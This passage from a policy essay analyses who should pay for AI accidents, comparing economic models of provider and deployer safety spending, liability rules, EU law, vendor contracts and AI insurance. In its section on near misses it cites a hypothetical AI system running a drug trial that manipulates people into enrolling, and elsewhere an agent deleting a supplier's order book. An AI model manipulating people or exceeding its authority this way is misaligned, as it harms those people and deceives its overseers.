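Even when checks are cheap, firms may not buy enough of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing deployers. The provider first chooses how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer can add its own safety spending before the deployers compete for customers. Accidents cost each deployer money in proportion to its sales, through penalties or lost reputation.

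Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model is about safety training, and it assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful. The same equations would fit a monitor that prevents accidents if it met that assumption, which is a generous one for monitoring.

Deployers in this model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but their move from one firm to another adds nothing to the industry's total. The deployer's own gain exceeds the industry's by a factor of

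(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of deployers and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With two deployers and a *γ* of 0.5, every $4 that one gains by cutting its accident costs takes $1 from the other, so the industry gains only $3. With five deployers, a gain of $7 for one takes a combined $4 from the rest.

The effect on spending depends on how quickly the returns to safety effort diminish. If doubling the effort halves the avoidable cost of accidents, two deployers aim for about 15% more effort than would be ideal for the industry, and five aim for about 53% more.

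That may still be too little, because the industry's ideal leaves out the benefit to customers when costs fall. When Tsoy includes it, deployers with a *γ* of 0.5 overspend only if there are at least eight of them. More competition also doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because each new rival reduces the other deployers' profits, which makes each of them want to spend less on safety.

When a provider makes its model safer, every deployer benefits, so the provider is often the best place to spend money on safety. But it has to spend before it negotiates its fees, and each deployer then pays only part of what the improvement is worth. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, captures half of the value, and has to quadruple its effort to double the benefit to each deployer. If the deployers are also spending on safety, the provider makes only a quarter of the effort that would be best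 for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

The provider doesn't always spend too little on safety. If it does all the safety work itself, strong competition among deployers can raise what they will pay for safety enough to make up for the share of the benefit that the provider fails to capture. As long as deployers are also spending on safety, they fill whatever gap the provider leaves, so the product is no less safe, but the safety costs more than necessary.

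Tsoy's model also supports the idea that contracts can settle who pays. If the law moved part of the existing accident costs from deployers to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and neither safety nor profits would change. This result assumes that the contract fixes the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee. A provider could enforce such a contract only if it could see what the deployer was doing.

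### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives supporters of this view an argument against intervening. In its model, a provider does some safety work, a deployer adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the total amount of safety work. Each extra unit of work costs more than the last.

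In the simplest example, a provider and a deployer share revenue equally. The provider does 0.25 units of safety work and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The deployer would add 0.25 no matter how much the provider did, so if the provider did nothing, the product would have only 0.25 units and the provider would lose revenue.

Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.4, a standard it already exceeds at 0.5. The provider can now stop its safety work altogether, because the deployer would have to supply the whole 0.4 itself. Stopping is more profitable for the provider, which loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The product's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

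Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce this result. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and to its lack of competition and bargaining over fees. The formulas suggest the costs matter most. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of safety costs the deployer the same amount, so the deployer brings the product up to a fixed level of safety whatever the provider has done. The provider already knows the deployer will fill any gap, so a legal minimum below that level gives it no new reason to cut back. A minimum above that level makes the product safer, but if it is too strict, deployers may stop using the provider's model.

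The better assumption for monitoring probably depends on the kind of check. A deployer can buy more text filtering at a constant price per call, as in Tsoy's model. Human review may be closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption, since a firm that needs more of it must take people off increasingly valuable work.

Laufer and colleagues' result is also a poor argument against regulation in general. They find that a rule covering only the provider does not backfire. In the same simple example, a rule that requires the provider to contribute at least 0.5 and the deployer to bring the total to 1 doubles the product's safety and leaves both firms better off. Each firm would have done more if it could have relied on the other to do the same. A private contract could also achieve this if it fixed both firms' efforts and each could verify the other's. But the firms in this model negotiate only over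 how to split the revenue, which is not enough.

### When the victim is a stranger

Both models assume that an unsafe product costs the firms money. Tsoy also limits the analysis to "lower-impact errors" and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads its customers will lose some of them, but people who have never bought anything from either firm can't reduce its revenue by switching to a competitor.

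In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no firm has to pay for. This doesn't change what the firms do, but it can greatly change what would be best overall. The same equations apply to harm to outsiders. Suppose, as in the wholesaler's case, that accidents cost outsiders ten times what they cost the deployer, and that safety work reduces both costs in the same proportion. With two deployers and the earlier assumptions, the best level of effort is then about 3.3 times what the deployers choose, whereas competition had raised their effort by only 15%.

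But Tsoy also shows that making products safer could increase the total harm by increasing sales, if most of the harm is of a kind that safety work can't prevent. In that case, it might be better to sell less of the product than to spend more on making it safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, as with AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent. The person pictured is harmed but need not be a customer of anyone involved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as the defining market failure for policymakers, because firms that deploy unverified agents keep the gains while everyone shares the risk.

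Agents can also harm people far removed from the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent's purchase order, which affects the seller, a rival seller, the manufacturer's cash and possibly the safety of workers who use the goods. None of them agreed to let the agent place orders. No one can make a firm pay for the harm without tracing it to that firm.

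Authors and artists are often outsiders too, but copyright owners can sue, so OpenAI and Microsoft offer copyright terms that give their customers a reason to keep the filters on. Those terms divide up a legal risk that copyright law had already created. If the shops have no claim against the wholesaler, neither the wholesaler nor its provider has such a risk to divide by contract.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers are a better counterexample, because nearly all the victims of a biological attack would be strangers to the company. Sharma and colleagues worked under a safety policy that Anthropic had set for itself. The company also blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, and justified it by the possibility of catastrophic misuse. A provider may therefore do more to protect outsiders than its customers would ask for.

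But this protection lasts only as long as the provider chooses to offer it, and a rival that blocks less can win over frustrated customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary measures work in the long run. A large enough disaster would also leave any firm unable to pay the damages it owed. Constitutional Classifiers screen only for help with weapons, so they would not stop the wholesaler's agent from deleting the supplier's order book.

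## The case for making deployers liable

When contracts don't protect people outside them, the law can decide who compensates those people. One view is that the deployer should pay, because it chooses the task, sees the context and can check the output before anyone acts on it. In 2023, a New York lawyer was found to have cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer could have looked them up, while OpenAI could hardly have known that the answer would end up before a judge.

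The same argument applies to the wholesaler, which decides whether its agent needs the power to delete orders. A provider with millions of customers can't judge that for each of them. People also seem to check more when they expect to be held responsible for the result, and the Gusto engineer gave this reason for verifying infrastructure changes by hand. A court can also ask whether a deployer checked an answer without examining the model's training.

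### What a surgeon gains from checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) puts this view into an economic model. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as when a surgeon chooses between an established drug and an operation. The operation earns the surgeon more, but it sometimes harms the patient and damages the surgeon's reputation. Before choosing, the surgeon can buy an AI recommendation, and then pay more to check whether it is a hallucination, meaning a plausible answer with no sound basis.

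In this model, accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI bases its answer on sound information. Those answers are always right, and the rest are right half the time, by chance. A check catches some hallucinations and never rejects a sound answer.

This example uses the numbers behind one of the paper's graphs, treating each unit as $1,000. An operation is worth $4,000 to the surgeon. It would harm 30% of patients, costing each of them $20,000 and the surgeon $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

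Suppose the AI's accuracy is 0.5 and the surgeon sees 200 patients. The AI recommends surgery for 120 of them, and surgery would harm 15 of those patients. Checking all 120 recommendations costs $24,000 and stops 40 operations. Twelve of the 40 would have harmed the patient, and the other 28 would have gone well because the AI's guess was right. The surgeon also loses $160,000 by giving up the 40 operations, so the total cost of checking is $184,000.

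If the surgeon is liable for harm, avoiding 12 injuries saves the surgeon $288,000, so the surgeon checks the AI's recommendations. If the AI provider is liable instead, avoiding those injuries saves the surgeon only $48,000 in reputational damage. The surgeon then follows every recommendation without checking, and 15 patients are harmed instead of three.

Deployer liability gives the right incentive here because the surgeon pays all the costs of checking and gets all the benefits. The surgeon also stops checking at the right time, when accuracy reaches about 0.89 and a check is no longer worth $200. If the provider were liable instead, this surgeon would not check at any level of accuracy.

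A surgeon with more reputation to lose may check even when the provider pays for the harm. But De Chiara and colleagues show that provider liability still distorts the decision, sometimes by making surgeons too cautious. A surgeon who expects to skip the check may avoid the AI altogether to protect their reputation, even when using it with a check would have been worthwhile.

### Why the provider stops improving its model

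The drawback of deployer liability is that it gives the provider no reason to make the AI more accurate. In the model, customers can't see how much a provider has invested in accuracy, so they pay for the accuracy they expect. A provider that spent more would get the same price. Customers realise this and expect no investment, and the provider makes none.

A provider that has to pay for injuries has a reason to invest in accuracy. In the surgeon's case, each extra percentage point of accuracy saves the provider $30 per patient. The saving falls to $6 if the surgeon checks, because the check catches four out of five hallucinations anyway. Customers who are better at checking can therefore end up with a less accurate model.

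The table applies the paper's formulas to the same surgeon. "Value" is what the surgeon and provider gain per patient after subtracting all harm, checking and investment.

| Accuracy before the provider invests | Deployer liable | Provider liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Value $200, 2.4% of patients harmed | AI not sold |
| 0.5 | Value $1,120, 1.5% harmed | Value $990, 5.5% harmed |
| 0.8 | Value $2,040, 0.6% harmed | Value $2,190, 1.6% harmed |
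| 0.9 | Value $2,360, 1.5% harmed | Value $2,600, 0.3% harmed |

With these numbers, the better rule changes at an accuracy of about 0.65. De Chiara and colleagues prove a more general result. For risky activities, deployer liability can be better only where it leads the deployer to check and the check is worth its cost. Provider liability always does better once the underlying technology is accurate enough, so the best rule may change as models improve. For activities safe enough that the expert would go ahead even without the AI, provider liability is better at any accuracy.

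In the row for 0.8, provider liability ranks higher even though it harms more than twice as many patients, because a surgeon who doesn't check also performs more successful operations. This ranking depends on how injuries are weighed against successful operations, and anyone who gives injuries extra weight would keep the deployer liable for longer.

A better model can also end checking too soon. Suppose the surgeon would lose $20,000 in reputation, which is enough to make checking worthwhile even when the provider is liable. The surgeon then stops checking once accuracy passes 0.83, although a check is worth its cost up to 0.96. A tiny improvement in the technology can push accuracy past 0.83. The provider then invests more because nobody else is catching its mistakes, and accuracy rises to 0.91. Even so, the share of patients harmed nearly triples, from 0.5% to 1.4%, and total value falls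 slightly. If the surgeon had been liable, the checks would have continued.

The crossover at 0.65 isn't an estimate for real products. The model has only one customer, and a real provider can spread the cost of an improvement over many, which strengthens the case for provider liability. The assumption that accuracy is hidden also favors provider liability. If customers could observe accuracy, they would pay more for a more accurate AI, and deployer liability would lead to the right investment and the right amount of checking. Independent testing therefore helps the case for deployer liability, though a surgeon would need to know how often the AI fails on a particular kind of patient, which a general test score doesn't show.

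A provider can also accept liability voluntarily to convince customers that it will invest. De Chiara and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims.

### Making the provider pay only if the deployer checked

The paper also considers a compromise in which the surgeon is liable for harm unless the surgeon checked the AI's answer, in which case the provider is liable. This gives the surgeon a strong reason to check and still leaves the provider a reason to invest. When courts can tell whether a check took place, ordinary deployer liability can beat both alternatives only if checking is worth the effort, accuracy is moderate, the surgeon's reputation matters little, and courts cannot establish what the check found.

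A court may often be able to see that a surgeon ran a check, but not whether the surgeon acted on the result. The surgeon could then ignore a bad result, operate anyway and leave the provider to pay. In the original example, the surgeon would keep buying $200 checks until accuracy reached about 0.95, but the checks wouldn't make any patient safer. Similarly, a law firm's records might show that someone opened every case the AI cited, but not whether that person noticed that one of them didn't support the argument.

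The compromise also fails once the AI is so accurate that the surgeon stops checking it. The provider is then free of liability and has no reason to improve the model further.

Some contracts already resemble this rule. In a narrow version, OpenAI's copyright cover ends if the customer disables the filters. *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), advice on contracts from the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes a broader version for software that a vendor produces with AI. The vendor would be liable for a security flaw in the code as delivered and tested, and the customer would bear the risk of running that code in an untested environment. For a financial model, the customer would also bear the risk of decisions made without the required sign-off. A sign-off is easy to prove, but the person who signed may not have checked anything.

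### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them. These systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must report any serious incident immediately, starting with the provider.

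Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". This kind of rule would remove much of the advantage a firm like the wholesaler gets from having no records. But a deployer may not control logs that a provider holds, so the rule may not cover them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design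 changes.

The wholesaler's ordering agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 26 wouldn't apply to it. The article also doesn't say who compensates a victim. The EU withdrew a separate proposal that, according to De Chiara and colleagues, would have presumed deployers to be at fault for a broad range of damage. A victim may be able to use a breach of Article 26 as evidence of negligence, depending on national law.

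Proving compliance could be hard for smaller firms. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that a firm needs a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. An organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. Most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but they often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system. A court trying to establish whether a deployer had checked an AI's answer would face the same lack of evidence.

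### How contracts divide the risk today

Anthropic's standard contract, like OpenAI's, puts most of the risk on deployers. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits the customer's purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic covers customers against third-party claims only over intellectual property. For most other claims, the terms cap each side's liability to the other at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data.

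Suppose the wholesaler paid Anthropic $50,000 last year and its agent causes the $400,000 loss. The wholesaler could recover at most $50,000, and probably much less because of the exclusion for lost data.

These terms are typical. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. Three providers, Cursor, Replit and JetBrains, also require users to reimburse them for certain claims or losses arising from use of the tools. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that every generative AI service it compared made users solely responsible for outputs and accepted no liability for them. None of the services explained how users could control what the model produced.

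Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with those for online software in general, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
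| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Liability caps are therefore not unique to AI. AI contracts differ more from other contracts in what vendors promise about the product. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample, and big customers can often negotiate better terms than the standard ones, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Such contracts affect the provider and deployer much as deployer liability does. The wholesaler bears nearly all of its own loss, so it has reason to check its agent, while the provider has less reason to invest in making the agent reliable. But the contracts give the supplier's shops no right to compensation from anyone. If the law doesn't either, the result is close to what De Chiara and colleagues find when nobody is liable. That outcome combines the faults of both rules, because the deployer checks only as far as its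 own losses and reputation justify, and the provider doesn't invest.

A contract between two firms doesn't ordinarily stop an outsider from suing either of them. A provider that is sued and has to pay might then try to recover the money from the deployer under a clause like Cursor's. Some laws limit how far firms can shift risk this way, and De Chiara and colleagues cite the EU's revised product liability rules as an example.

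### Deployers that can't check, can't be found or can't pay

Making a deployer liable helps only if the deployer can do something useful in response. *AI Insurance Gap*, a note from another law firm, Honigman, says courts and regulators increasingly hold the deploying business responsible for AI failures, though usually only if it was at fault. The note objects that this business has the least control over the technology. That objection is weaker for monitoring than for model design, because the wholesaler can restrict its agent's access without knowing how the model works.

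The case against making deployers liable is stronger when an agent takes hundreds of steps faster than anyone can read them. Treude points out that current terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, which suits an assistant under close supervision better than one working alone. In the surgeon example, a check that caught only 10% of hallucinations would never be worth $200. Deployer liability would then lead to no checking, and provider liability would be at least as good.

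The surgeon is also an unusually favourable example because the patient knows who operated. At an accuracy of 0.5, checking is worthwhile only if each avoided injury saves the surgeon about $15,300. Reputation accounts for $4,000 of that, so the surgeon must expect to pay at least 57% of the patient's $20,000 loss. A shop that can't tell whose agent emptied its supplier's order book will rarely recover close to 57% of its loss, and the firm responsible may have little reputation to lose with the shop.

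Even a deployer that victims can identify may be unable to pay the damages it owes. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both firms can pay in full, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if either couldn't. This limitation is serious because most companies in the European Union are small or medium-sized, and most of those are at the smaller end. Few of these smaller companies could cover a loss like the supplier's and shops' $4 million. One version of Shavell's remedy is to keep the deployer liable for as much as it can pay and make the provider cover the rest. The paper credits this version to earlier work by Hay and Spier on manufacturers.

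## The case for making providers liable and having insurers watch them

If providers had to cover whatever deployers couldn't pay, they would have some reason to keep deployers' agents under control. Supporters of provider liability go further and would make the provider pay for harm to outsiders whether or not the deployer can. A provider can build one monitor for all its customers and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. If it also has to pay for harm the monitor misses, no regulator has to tell it which checks to run or how strict to make them.

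The wholesaler's check prevents $60,000 of expected harm a year to the supplier and the shops (1.5% of $4 million). A provider liable for this harm would spend $12,000 on computing for the check and pay the $2,000 rebate that persuades the wholesaler to leave it on. It would also expect to pay $20,000 a year for incidents the check doesn't prevent, so it would have to charge the wholesaler about $34,000 more. A rival that left out the check would have to charge $80,000 more.

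The wholesaler would then have less reason to restrict its own agent, just as the surgeon stops checking when someone else pays for the injuries. Provider liability therefore works best for checks the provider can run itself.

### What negligence law leaves out

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law lets providers escape liability too easily, because the victim usually has to point to a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Suppose OpenAI trains and tests a model in all the standard ways, and a criminal then gets around its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

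Courts also tend to ask narrow questions. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger of driving such a large car. Weil expects them to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have released a model it didn't understand. A provider that runs the same classifiers as its rivals would then be fairly safe from lawsuits, even if those classifiers miss a lot, and paying for better ones would add little legal protection.

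Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as American law already treats blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Such activities are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when done carefully. The provider would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the foreseeable harm that results, whatever precautions it had taken. It would have to decide for itself whether to add another layer of monitoring or hold the model back.

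The essay dates from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. Anthropic had proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a developer could follow best practice and still release something very dangerous.

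Weil argues that strict liability would hold back innovation only where a product's expected harm begins to rival its benefits. A wholesaler that valued its agent at less than the extra $34,000 would stop using it, and on Weil's view it should. The argument is weaker for products that benefit people who don't pay for them, because the provider would be liable for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

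Weil's argument also fits bioweapons and large cyberattacks better than it fits the wholesaler. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many businesses use software to place orders, and a court may not consider that abnormally dangerous. Providers can't monitor a downloaded model, so strict liability could affect only whether they release it and what safeguards they train into it.

### What victims can claim today

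The EU is about to move closer to strict liability for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

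This could encourage providers to leave monitoring on, because a hosted model stays under the provider's control and a court might treat a missing safeguard as a defect. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. So the supplier couldn't claim for its order book, nor could the shops claim for lost sales.

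The supplier would have to rely on national law, which generally requires proof of fault. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. The European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

California has also moved away from liability. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report on their models' risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm and caps penalties at $1 million.

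That leaves much of the question to American courts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US consumers filed some 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from the year before. It also describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits, and a solar company's claim that Google's AI search feature invented statements that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Cases like the solar company's are about what an AI system said, so they may settle little about liability for agents that delete a stranger's data.

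### When the damage exceeds what a provider can pay

The worst AI accidents could leave even the largest providers unable to pay the damages they owe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares such accidents to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

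*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents an economic model in which a developer chooses how novel to make its product, and then whether to release it to everyone at once or test it on a small group first. More novel products have less predictable side effects. These harm each of *N* households as much as they harm the developer, but the developer counts only its own share of the harm, 1/(*N* + 1). It therefore releases some products immediately that it should test first, and keeps selling some that it should withdraw.

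If the developer has to pay for all the harm to households after it occurs, it makes the socially best choices. Guerreiro and colleagues call this a tax, but it works like full strict liability. This approach fails when the payment can't exceed the developer's revenue, because the developer then ignores any harm above that amount.

The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Suppose a product earns $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Monitoring costs $50 million and cuts the chance to 0.1%, which prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. The table shows what the developer would decide under different rules.

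| Rule | Expected payment without monitoring | Expected payment with monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $2 billion | $200 million | Stays on |
| Liability up to the product's revenue | $10 million | $1 million | Goes off |
| Tax on expected harm, paid before release | $2 billion | $200 million | Stays on |
| Full liability, but the developer thinks the risk is 100 times smaller | $20 million | $2 million | Goes off |

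A tax on expected harm works even when the developer couldn't pay for the harm itself. In the model, the tax exceeds the developer's revenue only when the product shouldn't be on the market anyway. But a company might owe a large sum for harm that never happens, which would make the tax hard to enforce. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a perfect tax would depend on the developer's beliefs about the risk, which the developer would have a reason to lie about. By their formula, though, those beliefs only affect an adjustment for the developer's own share of the harm, which is tiny in a large population. A more serious difficulty is that a regulator would have to estimate the expected harm and revise the estimate whenever the provider changed its monitoring.

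They conclude that regulators should require testing and approve each release. They find that even then, developers can have an incentive to choose projects that are too risky.

Limiting liability to one product's revenue overstates the problem for a large provider, since victims could normally claim against everything the company owns. In the example, monitoring saves a liable company 0.9% of what it has to lose. That saving exceeds $50 million for any company with more than about $5.6 billion at stake, and Google and Microsoft have far more.

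The limit on what a company can pay affects additional precautions more than the first ones. Suppose a second layer of monitoring costs $75 million and halves the remaining risk. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, but a company with $50 billion to lose saves only $25 million, less than the layer costs. Small providers have too little to lose to justify even the first layer. Strict liability may also be the wrong choice for them, since Shavell found that a lack of assets weakens incentives more under strict liability than under negligence.

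### Reaching beyond one company's assets

Weil proposes making providers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the same kind of deception could have caused, because nobody could collect the full damages after such a disaster.

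This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If a company could pay at most $5 billion and there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages could cover harms of up to $5 trillion. With only 10 near misses per disaster, the limit would be $50 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how bad each incident might have been, and Weil acknowledges that the methods for this still need work.

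Punitive damages would reward a provider whose monitor stops an attack before anyone gets hurt, since no victim could sue. But they would make keeping records legally riskier, since a court could use the provider's logs to see how close an incident came to disaster.

Friedman would instead make the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one can't. US states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies cover the claims of one that fails. If a provider with $100 billion caused $200 billion of harm, its rivals would owe the other $100 billion. A rival with a quarter share would owe $25 billion if the first provider's safeguards failed in this way, and Friedman expects this shared liability to lead to joint safety agreements and outside audits.

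Companies might take more risks if their rivals share the bill. To address this, Friedman prefers to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can. Friedman also points out that victims already bear the remaining costs under current law, and that rivals are in a better position than victims to object.

The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the proposal. Friedman suggests basing each company's share on measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A provider that improved its monitoring would still owe the same share of its rivals' damages, because none of these measures depends on monitoring. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found providers liable.

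Compulsory insurance is another option. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for requiring it only of the few frontier AI companies, and only for specific catastrophic risks, with cover of about $2 billion or more. The companies couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to correct the parent's misjudgments.

Trout doubts that insurers would offer this much cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost 6% to 10% of the insured amount, and the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million. Trout would therefore encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the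 companies didn't.

Two billion dollars would cover only 1% of $200 billion in damage, and the largest providers could pay that much themselves. The stronger argument for Trout's plan is that it would create an institution whose only job is to understand these risks, with its own money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes an alternative in which investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. In return, the developer pays them something like a premium.

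Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California policy group that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. If a provider isn't liable for harm to outsiders, it has no reason to insure against their claims, and an insurer with no claims to pay has no reason to inspect the provider's monitoring.

### How an insurer can keep monitoring on

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't monitor, or charge it more. It can also inspect the company's systems, make the company pay the first part of any loss, and reject a claim if the company broke the policy's conditions. Trout describes examples from other industries, such as American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

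Car insurance also offers some evidence that being watched changes behaviour. Trout cites a US study in which drivers could accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount. Those who accepted were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

An insurer can reward the wholesaler for keeping its check on only if the insurer knows whether the check is on. Trout and colleagues suggest getting this information from providers and cloud companies, which can see whether a customer has content filtering enabled, how often the filter blocks requests, and sometimes whether an agent stops for human approval when it should. The insurer could then adjust the premium during the year instead of relying on a form the wholesaler filled in months earlier.

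Rejecting claims is a cruder method. The threat of rejection may keep the check on, but if the wholesaler turns it off anyway and can't pay, the shops lose their best chance of compensation. The insurer also needs records to prove that the check was off.

Insurers can save money without making anyone safer. Trout warns that because a liability insurer pays for successful claims, it may help customers hide damaging information or comply only in appearance. With AI, it might advise a company to keep fewer logs. Trout prefers clear and strict liability because it leaves less to gain from legal tactics. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that dominates the market may want all its customers to meet the industry's usual standard, but it has little reason to raise that standard.

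Competition can weaken insurers' efforts too. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't have that expense. Insurers competing hard for business may also ask less of their customers.

The size of the policy matters as well. Industry insiders told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The wholesaler needs only $4.4 million of cover, so it would probably get a standard policy and little advice.

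The pollution studies Trout reviews show a similar pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made it worse or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm. These findings support Trout's plan for a few large providers more than they support relying on insurers to watch thousands of small deployers.

### What insurers offer now

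Insurers still cover AI agents mostly by accident. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to these agents was in policies that don't mention AI, such as those for cyberattacks and professional mistakes. Insurers that haven't priced the risk are unlikely to offer discounts to customers who monitor it.

Many insurers are now trying to drop this exposure. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. An exclusion gives a deployer more reason to monitor, because the deployer again bears its own losses. But it also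 makes a small deployer's victims less likely to be compensated.

Some insurers sell AI-specific cover, either as an add-on to another policy or separately. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are competing to help insurers price the risk, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI.

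Few of these policies are likely to require monitoring. Trout and colleagues recommend paying claims only if the customer has kept up good practice, and they urge insurers to "begin" working with providers to see which safeguards customers have on. They would have little reason to recommend this if insurers already did it routinely. Trout, who led both works, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sets a safety standard for AI agents and would benefit if insurers demanded more checks.

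This market is also not set up to watch providers. Trout and colleagues deal mainly with deployers and with companies that build products on other companies' models. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, because three providers supply more than 80% of the market and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Such a policy might give a deployer a reason to keep good logs, since it could need them to show that an accident came from its own setup, which is covered, and not from the model.

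### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent, since it also covers a fast-changing technology whose users can switch off protections they find annoying. For years, insurers relied on questionnaires that quickly went out of date, and they had little financial reason to demand more. According to Trout, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though there were two major cyberattacks that year.

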